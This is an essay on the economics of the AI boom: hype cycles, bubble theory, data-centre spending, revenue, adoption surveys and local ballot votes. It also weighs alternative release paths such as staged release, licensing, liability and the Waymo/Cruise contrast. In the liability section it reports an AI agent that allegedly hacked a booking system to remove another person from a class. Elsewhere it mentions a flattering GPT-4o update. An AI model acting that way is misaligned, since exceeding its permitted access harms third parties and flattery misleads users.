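In August 2024, The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* extended Mullany's work. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement to despondency and then to widespread adoption. Of those that fall into the trough, six in ten never recover. If both figures describe the same set of technologies, about half of them enter the trough and two-fifths of that half recover, which gives the fifth that complete the cycle.

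A company that assumes a technology in the "trough" will recover is therefore more likely to be wrong than right. But the six-in-ten figure is a poor forecast for language models, since most technologies that never recovered from the trough did not have a billion users. Gartner can also rename, split or drop a technology, so almost any history is compatible with the curve, and counting how many technologies recover can't fix that.

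### How expectations grow

Hype can begin with an honest but uncertain forecast. Well before ChatGPT, Cross noted in *An understanding of AI’s limitations is starting to sink in* that the consultancy PwC expected AI to add $16 trillion to the world economy by 2030, and that its rival McKinsey expected $13 trillion. A founder raising money can quote such a figure and ask investors to imagine a small share of it.

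If investors agree, journalists report the high valuation, and publicists send them more stories of the same kind. Goldman (2024), in *Generative AI is getting kicked off its pedestal*, recalls that pitches about generative AI were already filling her inbox in the late summer of 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Managers at other companies read the coverage and worry that competitors will get ahead. Hiltzik (2024), in *The air begins to leak out of the overinflated AI bubble*, describes companies that bought AI for fear of missing out and then struggled to find a use for it. Their purchases still count as revenue, which forecasters take as evidence of demand in their next forecast.

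Suppliers can add to the effect by financing their own customers. In September 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would fill its new data centres with Nvidia's chips. Gartner's charts also influence when companies invest, which technologies governments fund and which start-ups people take seriously, according to the University of Edinburgh Business School.

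Suppose companies buy $100 of AI on its merits, and every $100 of purchases leads other companies to spend another $80 out of fear. That $80 prompts a further $64, and so on, until total sales reach $500. Four-fifths of the apparent demand then comes from companies reacting to each other's purchases. The process also works in reverse, so if purchases on merit fall by $20, total sales eventually fall by $100.

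### A dud and a miracle

In 2023 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent sceptic, warned that the industry might fail commercially. His essay *What If Generative AI Turned Out to be a Dud?* argued that models invented facts and nobody had a convincing plan to prevent this, so customers other than programmers and copywriters would lose interest. Those two groups could not support the valuations, he reasoned, and OpenAI might have trouble justifying even its $29 billion valuation at the time.

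Three years later OpenAI was worth $852 billion, about 29 times as much. A valuation can itself be hype, but OpenAI's revenue also grew far beyond the hundreds of millions of dollars that Marcus believed the whole field was earning. Marcus was right that invented facts would remain a problem, but he wrongly assumed that customers would not pay for a tool with that fault. He also underestimated programming, which became one of the industry's best markets. He did, however, phrase his warning as a question and use "could" more often than "will".

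*The AI Revolution Is Already Losing Steam* (Mims, 2024), a Wall Street Journal article, reported in May 2024 that Elon Musk had just said human-level AI would arrive the following year. 2025 ended without a system that could do everything a person can. But Mims was also wrong to write in the same article that AI's rate of improvement was slowing. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, less than four months later.

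Many commentators thought the bubble was bursting in the summer of 2024. The New Statesman (2024) suggested that people might remember 24 July, a bad day for technology shares, as the start of a crash. The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index dominated by technology companies, closed at about 17,340 that day and was 39 per cent higher on 4 December 2026, even after two months of heavy losses. The economist Daron Acemoglu was more careful about timing, predicting in *Markets have overestimated AI-driven productivity gains, says MIT economist* (Acemoglu, 2024) that the hype would probably last a while and do more damage than an early crash.

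### What a bubble can pay for

Some economists think that investors who lose money in a bubble can leave the public better off. Carlota Perez set out the best-known version of this argument in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). She divides each technological revolution since the eighteenth century into two periods. In the first, financiers pour money into the new technology and build more infrastructure than anybody can yet use profitably. A crash follows, and governments often write new rules. In the second, established businesses use the cheap infrastructure, and the benefits spread more widely.

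Perez identified her pattern in hindsight, from only five quite different revolutions. Her theory offers little help in judging whether a crash is near. It also doesn't show whether the infrastructure benefited society more than other uses of the same labour and materials would have.

Lubos Pástor and Pietro Veronesi offer a more exact account in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009). They show that share prices can soar and then fall even if investors behave rationally and the technology succeeds. Part of the reason is that uncertainty about growth makes a share more valuable. Suppose a company will pay its shareholders $1 next year and investors require a return of 10 per cent. If the payment will grow by 5 per cent a year for ever, the share is worth

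$1 ÷ (0.10 − 0.05) = $20.

Now suppose growth is equally likely to be 2 or 8 per cent. The average is still 5 per cent, but the share is worth $12.50 in the bad case and $50 in the good one. That averages $31.25, so uncertainty has raised the share's price by more than half.

The fall comes from a change in the kind of risk. While a technology is small, investors can protect themselves by also owning shares in unrelated companies. Once the whole economy depends on it, owning other shares no longer protects them, so they demand a higher return. If growth turns out to be 8 per cent but the required return rises to 12 per cent, the share in the example is worth $25, a fifth less than before, even though the better forecast came true. Pástor and Veronesi found patterns consistent with their theory in the histories of American railways and the internet.

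Their theory gives a reason not to treat a crash as proof that a technology failed or that its investors were fools, but it does not show that every boom is rational. Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch compared dozens of innovations in *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019) and found that some major technologies produced no bubble. Bubbles were more likely when nobody knew how companies would profit from an invention, when people told a compelling story about it, when inexperienced investors could take part, and when they could buy shares in companies focused almost entirely on it.

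AI has long met the first two conditions, but until recently it met the last one less fully, because people who wanted to bet on language models mostly had to buy shares in companies such as Microsoft and Google, which have other large businesses. Ordinary investors got a more direct way to bet on them when Anthropic went public in November 2026.

### Rails, cables and chips

In Britain's railway mania of the 1840s, shares lost more than half their value, and promoters abandoned many of the lines Parliament had approved. Companies still built thousands of miles of track, much of which stayed in use for over a century. During the dot-com boom, telecommunications companies laid far more optical fibre than their customers needed. By October 2002, technology shares had fallen almost 80 per cent from their peak, according to the New Statesman, but later internet companies could use the cables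 cheaply.

A data centre's buildings, power lines and transformers can remain useful for decades, but its chips, which account for much of the cost, become outdated much sooner. Large cloud companies usually spread the cost of their servers over five or six years. In 2025 Amazon cut the period for some of its servers from six years to five because AI hardware was improving so fast.

Changing the assumed lifespan of chips by a year or two makes a large difference to a company's reported profits. If a company buys $120 billion of chips and expects them to last six years, it records a cost of $20 billion a year. If they last only three years, the true cost is $40 billion a year, and the company has been overstating its profits by $20 billion a year.

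An old chip still works after a better one appears, but it becomes unprofitable when its owner could earn more by giving the same space and electricity to a newer one. As long as computing is scarce, customers will rent old chips too. In a crash, customers would have plenty of new chips to choose from, so old ones would lose value just when their owners most needed the income.

Trained models and research methods might last longer than the equipment. A model with public weights can still be used after its maker goes bankrupt, although somebody has to pay for the computing each time. The railway comparison is only partly reassuring, because an AI bust would leave behind knowledge, buildings and power connections, but much of the money would have gone on equipment with a few useful years left.

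### Revenue and capital expenditure

Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips. The capital expenditure plans that three of the largest spenders gave investors at the start of 2026 were already very large compared with their sales.

| Company | Planned capital expenditure, 2026 | Revenue, 2025 | Planned spending as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
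| Amazon | About $200 billion | $717 billion | 28% |
| Alphabet (Google) | $175–185 billion | $403 billion | About 45% |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $201 billion | About 62% |

Amazon's figure includes warehouses, and most of the revenue in the table has little to do with chatbots. These companies can pay for much of their construction with profits from their other businesses, so they could survive a long wait for AI to pay off, though their shareholders would still have lost the money.

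Gartner (2026) estimated in October that owners of AI data centres would need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover announced capital spending and financing costs and make a 12 per cent return. If AI providers keep spending at their current pace, more than $3.5 trillion of infrastructure could be exposed to impairment, meaning that its owners might have to record it as worth less than they paid. That sum would not necessarily be lost, and Gartner sells advice to the businesses it is warning. But spread evenly over five years, $8.5 trillion would be $1.7 trillion a year, far more than language models have earned so far.

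OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had grown from $2 billion in 2023 to $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. OpenAI's computing capacity rose from 0.2 to 0.6 and then 1.9 gigawatts over the same period, so annualised revenue stayed at about $10 billion per gigawatt.

A one-gigawatt data centre that earned $10 billion a year for five years would recover Epoch AI's estimated building cost of $38 billion and leave $12 billion for electricity, staff, research and profit. Over three years, its revenue would not cover construction. This calculation is crude, because OpenAI rents most of its computing and buildings outlast chips, but it shows how heavily the business depends on chips staying useful or on revenue per gigawatt rising.

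OpenAI has already scaled back its spending plans. In November 2025, Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, or $175 billion a year on average. In February 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) suggested in December that revenue growth had lost momentum. Revenue can keep rising when its growth rate levels off, but a company that buys computing years ahead needs to predict that rate correctly.

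Anthropic has recently grown faster. It said in April 2026 that its annualised revenue had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Many of its customers are businesses that use Claude for programming, which Marcus thought could not support the industry.

### The autumn of 2026

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. According to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), it offered 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion, and the shares closed 17 per cent higher. The closing price valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, or 58 times its annualised revenue in April, though that revenue figure was seven months old. Only about a twentieth of its shares were on offer, so a fairly small group of buyers set the price for all of them.

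Anthropic's shares fell below $83 within a week, as Thomas Terrats wrote in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026), but by 4 December they stood about 45 per cent above that price. Nothing that happened to Claude in those two weeks could have changed its long-term usefulness nearly as much.

Other technology shares were falling. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5 per cent to 24,315, which was about 12 per cent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). 24/7 Wall St. reported that an index of chipmakers lost a quarter of its value over October and November. The Nasdaq fell again on 4 December, to 24,187. These losses are serious but far smaller than those of 2000 to 2002.

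Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) listed the worries behind the November fall in tech stocks, none of which was about whether the models work. Investors doubted that companies could finance their plans and earn a return on them, and feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction.

The boom has had a small effect on the wider economy relative to the amount spent. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by only about 0.3 per cent so far, because most of the money goes on imports, which add to other countries' output. Extra spending by people whose shares have gained value brings the total to about 0.6 per cent. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". If construction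 stopped suddenly, the direct loss of output would therefore be modest, though a crash in share prices could also make people cut their spending.

### Advertising in chatbots

Advertising lets OpenAI earn money from people who use ChatGPT for free, though in 2024 Altman called it "a last resort". OpenAI began testing advertisements in February 2026, for American adults using ChatGPT for free or on the cheapest subscription. It said that advertisers would not influence ChatGPT's answers or see people's conversations, and that it would keep advertisements away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics. That same month, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of advertising.

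Advertising could make free access financially sustainable, as it did for web search, but it may also make longer conversations more profitable. Under a subscription, the customer pays the same fee for a minute or an hour of chat, and the minute costs less to serve. OpenAI released its flattering update to GPT-4o even without advertising revenue at stake. The company's promise to keep advertisers out of the answers is useful, but it does not cover how long the model encourages people to keep chatting.

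### Did 95 per cent of company pilots fail?

Advertising cannot pay for everything, so the industry also needs businesses to buy its products. In August 2025 newspapers reported that 95 per cent of companies' generative AI pilots had failed. The figure, which unsettled investors, came from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), by Project NANDA, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

The group reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior managers at industry conferences. It reported that 60 per cent of organisations had considered an AI tool built for a particular task, 20 per cent had piloted one and 5 per cent had put one into regular use with a marked effect on productivity or profit. The other 95 per cent therefore includes organisations that never ran a pilot, and one in four of those that did run one succeeded.

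General-purpose chatbots did much better in the same study. About half of the organisations had piloted them and 40 per cent had put them into use. Employees at more than 90 per cent of the companies regularly used personal chatbot accounts for work, often without their employer's involvement. Any time they saved would not have appeared in official project results.

The sample was neither large nor random, and success was judged partly by what managers said. Project NANDA also develops technology for connecting AI agents, and its report recommended such systems as the remedy. The study is reasonable evidence that companies found it hard to turn custom AI tools into measurable profit in early 2025, but it does not show that 95 per cent of pilots failed.

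The spending could pay off even if 95 per cent of pilots really did fail. If each pilot costs $1 million and one in twenty succeeds, the programme breaks even when a success is worth $20 million. A large bank could gain that much from one good tool, but a small manufacturer probably could not.

Newer surveys give very different results because they ask different questions:

- McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025* found that 88 per cent of organisations regularly used AI in at least one part of their business, but only 39 per cent reported any effect on operating profit.
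- Researchers at the Wharton School, in *Accountable Acceleration* (2025), found that about three-quarters of business leaders reported a positive return on generative AI.
- *Firm Data on AI* (2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, found that about 70 per cent of firms used AI. More than 80 per cent had seen no effect on employment or productivity in the previous three years.
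- Gartner found that 22 per cent of organisations had scaled AI across several business units or put it first in their plans. About 11 per cent had no idea what their department spent on it in 2025.

Gartner (2023) forecast that more than 80 per cent of enterprises would have used generative AI by 2026, up from less than 5 per cent in 2023. That now looks roughly right for use of any kind. Dependable use on a large scale is much rarer, as one would expect from Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption.

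The gap is widest for agents. Gartner (2026) reported in October that only 17 per cent of organisations had deployed them, while more than 60 per cent expected to within two years. It also expected companies to cancel more than 40 per cent of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or poor risk control. It added that businesses' worries about generative AI had moved from what the models could do to whether applications were reliable and earned a return. Surveys from 2025 cover weaker models than those on sale now, so they probably understate what a company starting today could achieve.

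### Overpriced or useless?

Cisco, which makes equipment for the internet, was briefly the world's most valuable company in March 2000. Investors who bought its shares then correctly predicted that the internet would become enormous and would need Cisco's equipment. But they paid too much, and the shares did not return to their 2000 peak until December 2025.

The same could happen to AI companies, and competition makes it more likely. If several firms sell equally good models, customers can switch to the cheapest, which pushes prices close to costs. Customers such as hospitals and programmers would then keep most of the benefit, and investors who had paid for a near-monopoly would lose heavily.

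A fall in share prices does not support Bender and Hanna's view that AI is a con, just as a model's ability to prove theorems does not show that $1.75 trillion is a fair price for Anthropic. The critics have a stronger argument that spending has run ahead of revenue. That supports the claim that investors hurried the construction of data centres, but it is little evidence of whether any particular chatbot needed more testing before launch.

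A crash could still affect safety. A company short of money might cut its testing or put more advertising in its chatbot. It might also train fewer and smaller models, which would slow progress at the frontier more than Anthropic's six-week delay did. People who fear powerful AI could therefore welcome a crash, while people worried about weak products would regret it.

### Electricity and the ballot box

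Data centres need electricity as well as money. The International Energy Agency, in *Energy and AI* (2025), estimated that data centres of every kind used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's consumption, and expected the amount to more than double by 2030.

Ordinary text conversations account for little of AI's electricity use. Google reported in 2025 that a typical text request to Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours. At that rate, ten requests a day from each of a billion people would use about a tenth of a gigawatt on average. Training, video and agents that work for hours use much more.

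Demand is also more concentrated than the global share suggests. A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses about as much electricity as 800,000 American homes. If the local utility has to build power stations and lines for it, other customers may pay part of the cost.

On 3 November 2026, American voters voted against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

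These votes took place where data centres were already controversial, so they don't measure opinion across the whole country. A company that loses in one town can try another. But if enough towns refuse, new computing capacity will become scarcer and more expensive. The owners of existing data centres could then charge more and keep their old chips in use for longer, so local opposition might protect some of their investors.

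## Whether a slower path was available

A town that votes against a data centre still has no vote on how well chatbots are tested, so people who think language models reached the public too fast need to explain who could have slowed them down, and how. Companies, universities and governments have already tried most parts of a gradual path from research to tool, either with language models or with other technology.

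### Narrow systems first

On Hassabis's preferred path, a company would release tools for single tasks and keep general systems in the laboratory. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, Hassabis and Manyika (2026) say such tools suit problems that involve searching a vast number of possibilities, have enough data or a simulator to learn from, and have a clear objective to maximise or minimise. Protein structure meets all three conditions. An average protein could fold in roughly 10³⁰⁰ ways, biologists had already worked out about 150,000 structures, and a protein settles into a shape with low energy.

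Narrow systems could have done only a small part of what people now do with chatbots. Helping someone write a letter to a landlord, for example, has no precise objective, because nobody can write down a formula for a good letter.

AlphaFold has a free database and users in more than 190 countries, but it was expensive to create. The 150,000 structures it learned from would cost $18 billion to produce again, at Hill and Stein's figure of $120,000 for a new experiment, and most of the original money came from governments and charities. Google, which bought DeepMind in 2014, paid for the rest, and few laboratories have an owner that can support them on that scale. In 2019 alone, DeepMind lost about £477 million and its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of its debts.

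Still, commercial interests later affected how DeepMind released AlphaFold. When DeepMind described AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, it kept the code private and offered outsiders a website with a daily limit and a ban on commercial use. Its sister company, Isomorphic Labs, was using the system to look for drugs. More than 1,000 scientists objected, and DeepMind released the code for academic use that November.

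A public body took the same path without a rich owner. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, funded by its member states, began publishing experimental forecasts from an AI model in 2023. It put the model into regular service in February 2025 and kept its older, physics-based model running alongside. Weather is ideal for this approach because forecasters find out within days whether they were right. The centre also benefited because companies such as Google and Huawei had already shown that the method worked.

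Narrow language products had a harder time. The ones OpenAI tried before ChatGPT failed to catch on even among its own staff.

### Publicly funded models

Governments could instead pay for general models, so that developers would not depend on investors and could publish everything. Several groups have built models in roughly this way.

| Model | Who built it | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (July 2022) | More than 1,000 researchers, on a French public supercomputer | About 30% on a test where OpenAI's best model of the time scored about 57% |
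| OLMo 2 32B (March 2025) | Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit | Slightly better on average than GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model from July 2024 |
| Apertus 70B (September 2025) | Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre | At best comparable with Meta's Llama 3, from April 2024 |

BLOOM was about as large as GPT-3 and came out four months before ChatGPT. Its computing time was worth about €3 million. MMLU, the test in the table, offers four answers to each question, so random guessing would score 25 per cent. BLOOM scored barely higher, which suggests that it lacked good data and training in following instructions more than size.

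Training the language model Apertus took about six million chip-hours, which would cost $12 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Its makers published their data and methods and left out websites whose owners had objected to AI training, including pages copied before the owners objected. These practices address some of the critics' complaints about secrecy and copying by companies, but they do not make the model good enough to replace a commercial one.

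In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised the Allen Institute $152 million over five years. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent that much on computing and infrastructure every day and a half in the third quarter of 2026.

Supporters of a "CERN for AI" want governments to fund it jointly. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, put the cost at €30–35 billion for the first three years. The European Commission's pilot for a shared AI research body, launched in November 2025, has €107 million.

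The idea was much more affordable in 2022. CERN spends about 1.3 billion Swiss francs a year, many times the cost of GPT-4's final training run. By 2024 OpenAI's research computing cost more than three times CERN's budget. Speed would have been the bigger problem. Governments first backed the idea of CERN at a UNESCO conference in 1950, founded it in 1954 and had a working accelerator in 1957. If they had started on an AI equivalent when ChatGPT appeared and moved at the same pace, it would produce its first results in 2029. A public laboratory could have offered an alternative to ChatGPT only if governments had begun around 2015, when OpenAI's founders did.

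Stanford HAI described warnings about psychological harm from researchers who wanted a different public project. Universities and companies would work together on the scale of the Human Genome Project, building shared datasets, standard tests and computing facilities, and running large experiments on how models affect people. The researchers pointed out that radiologists at several cancer centres had already labelled a shared set of scans for training AI. The project would have cost far less than building frontier models, and it would have given companies the tests they lacked. But competition might have hurried it too, as it did the Human Genome Project, whose scientists brought their deadline forward after a private company, Celera, entered the field in 1998.

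### Staged release with published tests

A company that releases a model in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 and Astra, could also publish what it must find out before moving to the next stage. This would cost little compared with building the model. But the company usually chooses the tests, marks them and decides what counts as a pass. According to UN News (2026), a United Nations panel reported in July 2026 that developers carry out many of the safety assessments themselves.

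Laws in California, New York and Illinois now require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. They do not set a standard that a model has to meet, and the penalties can be small. California's law caps fines at $1 million, which Anthropic spends on computing in about 15 minutes. LawAI, a legal research group, notes that the cap applies even to incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

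Staged release can also include use by a company's own staff. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that a developer should send an auditor a "hash", a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights, and then use that model only for safety tests for a fixed number of days. The law might require 10 days at first and increase this to 90. Because any change to the weights changes the fingerprint, the developer could not test one version and use another. Training could continue during the wait, partly so that unused improvements would not pile up, and the auditor could allow early use in an emergency.

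A fixed waiting period removes the temptation to rush the tests through in a week, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but it does not ensure that developers look for the right faults. OpenAI had no test for flattery in April 2025, and a 90-day wait would not have changed that unless someone had thought to write one.

### A timetable for ChatGPT

The United Nations University essay *The Great AI Release* combines several of these ideas. It argues that scientific uses should have come first, because peer review and experiments catch errors there. The public would have received AI gradually, starting with low-risk uses, while schools, regulators and employers prepared. The essay calls this "parallel development" and makes some of the preparation a condition of wider release.

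It gives no dates or standards for moving from one step to the next. The timetable below is one way to supply them, starting from the day ChatGPT launched.

| Period | Who has access | Condition for the next step |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 to March 2023 | 10,000 scientists, programmers and paid testers | Outsiders have repeated the company's tests and published how often the model invents facts and citations |
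| April to September 2023 | 100,000 adult volunteers, and pupils in supervised school trials | The company has fixed the serious faults or restricted the uses they affect, and a school version does not lower exam results |
| October 2023 to March 2024 | 150,000 new adult users, compared with 150,000 on a waiting list | Mental health crises are not measurably more common among users |
| From April 2024 | All adults | To stay on sale, the company reports serious incidents and withdraws versions that cause them |

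A company could have tested each condition with the models and methods of the time. The school trial could have resembled the one in Turkey, which needed only about 1,000 pupils. Courts and teachers would have had more than a year's notice.

The public would have waited sixteen months. By Collis and Brynjolfsson's figures, that would have cost American users at least $97 billion in benefits by the end of 2024, minus whatever the early groups gained. To justify that loss at $13 million per death prevented, the delay would have had to avert harm equivalent to about 7,500 deaths, which is a lot to expect. But the third step doesn't depend on the second, so a company could have run both at once and opened the chatbot to adults in October 2023. That would have cut the delay to ten months and the cost to about $80 billion.

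The essay's conditions for wide release would have taken much longer to meet. One is that regulations are already in place, but the European Union proposed its AI Act in 2021 and only began applying the rules for general-purpose models in August 2025. Another is that systems can reliably detect AI-generated content, and this condition might still not be met. OpenAI launched a detector for AI-written text in January 2023 that recognised only 26 per cent of it, and withdrew it six months later.

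The essay is also too confident about science, since Galactica was a scientific model and still invented citations.

UNU concedes that restricting AI to institutions was not feasible, because open models were spreading, companies feared losing the market to less careful rivals, and the public had legitimate uses for the technology, such as tools for disabled people. The same objections apply to its gradual plan. A timetable that only one company follows does little to slow the others, so the plan needs someone to enforce it.

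### Approval before sale

A government could enforce testing by refusing to let a company sell a model that had not passed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei proposes a system based on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. As in his November proposals, official or licensed testers would examine models, and the government could block a release. The June plan would cover models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and the government could block a release only because of four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three.

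He says he did not ask for this sooner because regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about a complicated industry, an argument he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. In 2023 and 2024 he thought a law might impose pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers, so Anthropic supported disclosure first.

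If Amodei's system had existed in November 2022, ChatGPT would almost certainly have passed, because it could not plan a serious cyberattack or escape anyone's control. His list omits the faults ChatGPT actually had, such as inventing legal precedents and replying unsafely to people in distress. The proposal therefore addresses fears about powerful AI but does almost nothing about the concern that companies sell weak products too early.

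Drug approval comes closer to what the second group wants, since a company has to show that its product works for a particular illness. But Amodei notes that a drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the American or European system, and he wants that system to move faster. At that pace, a chatbot submitted in 2022 would come out around 2030, and it has no single purpose to test. Regulators do better when they approve a specific use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, most of them for reading scans, without having to decide whether AI in general is safe.

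China has tried something like approval for chatbots. Since August 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering many generative AI services to the public. Baidu let a limited group try its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until 31 August. By the end of 2024 the authorities had registered 302 services, so a state can delay mass release without destroying its industry. But the assessment mostly covers political content, so it gives little idea of how well a regulator could judge reliability.

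American critics of an "FDA for AI" object that it would protect the biggest companies. Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor replied a few weeks later that licensing would concentrate the market and that nobody could enforce it for long, because the cost of training a model of a given ability keeps falling. Amodei's threshold would spare small developers, but it has the same enforcement problem, because a model that needs a licence this year may be cheap enough to train without one in a few years.

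Regulators may also depend too heavily on the companies they oversee. The FAA left part of the certification of Boeing's 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. AI regulators would have even less expertise of their own than the FAA. Lifland expects disputes over which models to block, because the science of risk assessment is still poor. He still supports giving regulators the power to block models, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's risks against their own gains.

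Governments can also use such a power arbitrarily. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, the US Department of Commerce made Anthropic suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Amodei asks for protection against political favouritism, and a company could cite a published test to challenge a decision. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that senators negotiating a bill in September wanted to combine a power to block unsafe models with a legal duty of care. Their draft would also override state AI laws.

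### Making companies pay for harm

Liability lets the company choose its launch date but makes it pay for any harm to outsiders. In the two-firm example, a large enough charge for that harm made both firms wait.

The law can set that charge in different ways. Under negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable precautions. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea* (Kahn, 2026) gives the example of a tiger's owner, who is strictly liable in many places. The choice of rule affects how soon companies launch products. Suppose nobody knows how to stop a model from inventing facts. A company that takes every known precaution is not negligent, so it can launch at once without expecting to pay for the harm those errors cause. Under strict liability, it would have to pay, so it would need to consider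 whether the product was worth launching yet.

American politicians in both parties took up AI liability after the hacking incidents of 2026. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The Trump administration also supports legal liability, though Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects fights over who pays.

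Those disputes will be hard to settle. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. The model's maker, the business that turned it into an agent, the cloud company that ran it and the man who gave the instruction could each be partly responsible. If the model's weights are public, its maker may not know the agent exists.

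Strict liability can also deter useful products. AI companies' American revenue in 2024, about $7 billion, was a small fraction of what their products were worth to users. If the products had done $10 billion of harm to other people, the country would still have been far better off, but companies that had to pay for all of it would have lost money. Ramakrishnan discusses such "externalized benefits" in a law article comparing negligence with strict liability. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, the law professor Gabriel Weil avoids part of the problem by concentrating on harm to third parties. He is less concerned with how companies serve their own customers, who can at least choose whether to use a product.

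The threat of a lawsuit deters a company less when the damage could exceed what the company can pay. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $10 billion. A company worth $1.75 trillion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is $1.75 billion, less than a fifth of the total. Smaller companies reach their limit at much lower levels of damage. Kahn's newsletter noted that Character.AI, which bereaved families have sued, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

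Compulsory insurance could help, since an insurer would charge careless companies more. But insurers are backing away from AI risks, according to Allen's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), and LawAI thinks that, because of how insurers behave, stricter liability will not make many kinds of AI safer. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes the opposite approach, giving companies immunity from lawsuits in return for outside audits and disclosure. That would produce more information about faults but give companies less reason to fix them.

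Liability looks most useful for the moderate harms of early chatbots, which were serious enough to sue over but small enough for a company to pay for. Even for these harms, strict liability would only spare a family suing over a death from proving that the company was careless, and they would still have to prove that the chatbot caused the death.

### Two routes to a driverless taxi

Self-driving cars allow a rare comparison between a patient company and a hurried one. Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009, let selected members of the public ride in its cars in Phoenix from 2017, and opened a fully driverless service to everyone there in 2020. Cruise, which General Motors bought in 2016, began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022 and hoped for $1 billion in revenue by 2025.

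California required both companies to proceed in stages, with separate permits to test with a safety driver, to test without one and to carry paying passengers. In August 2023 the state allowed both to run paid driverless services throughout San Francisco at any hour.

That October, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, saying the company had misrepresented the safety of its vehicles and had not at first disclosed the dragging. Cruise took its cars off the road nationwide. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

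Waymo was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week by April 2025. Its researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found that the driverless cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury. The study is the company's own, but the slower route clearly produced a working product that the public still accepts on the roads.

The comparison is imperfect. Cruise developed its cars for nine years before it charged for a driverless ride, which was hardly reckless by the standards of chatbots, and its lack of candour did as much damage as its speed. Waymo could afford to wait because, like DeepMind, it had Google's money.

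California's driverless taxi permits gave the state a quick way to stop one company without banning its rival, although they did not prevent the accident. Nobody had an equivalent power over ChatGPT. ChatGPT also gained a million users in five days, while a taxi company has to add cars one at a time. A taxi crash happens in public and involves a vehicle with an identifiable owner, but many of ChatGPT's harms happened in private conversations that came to light months later.

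### How much time restraint could have bought

Google, Anthropic and Character.AI also had capable chatbots in 2022, and DeepMind had described one called Sparrow. If OpenAI had kept ChatGPT private, another company would have released a similar chatbot, though perhaps not quickly, because Google and Anthropic were reluctant to release theirs.

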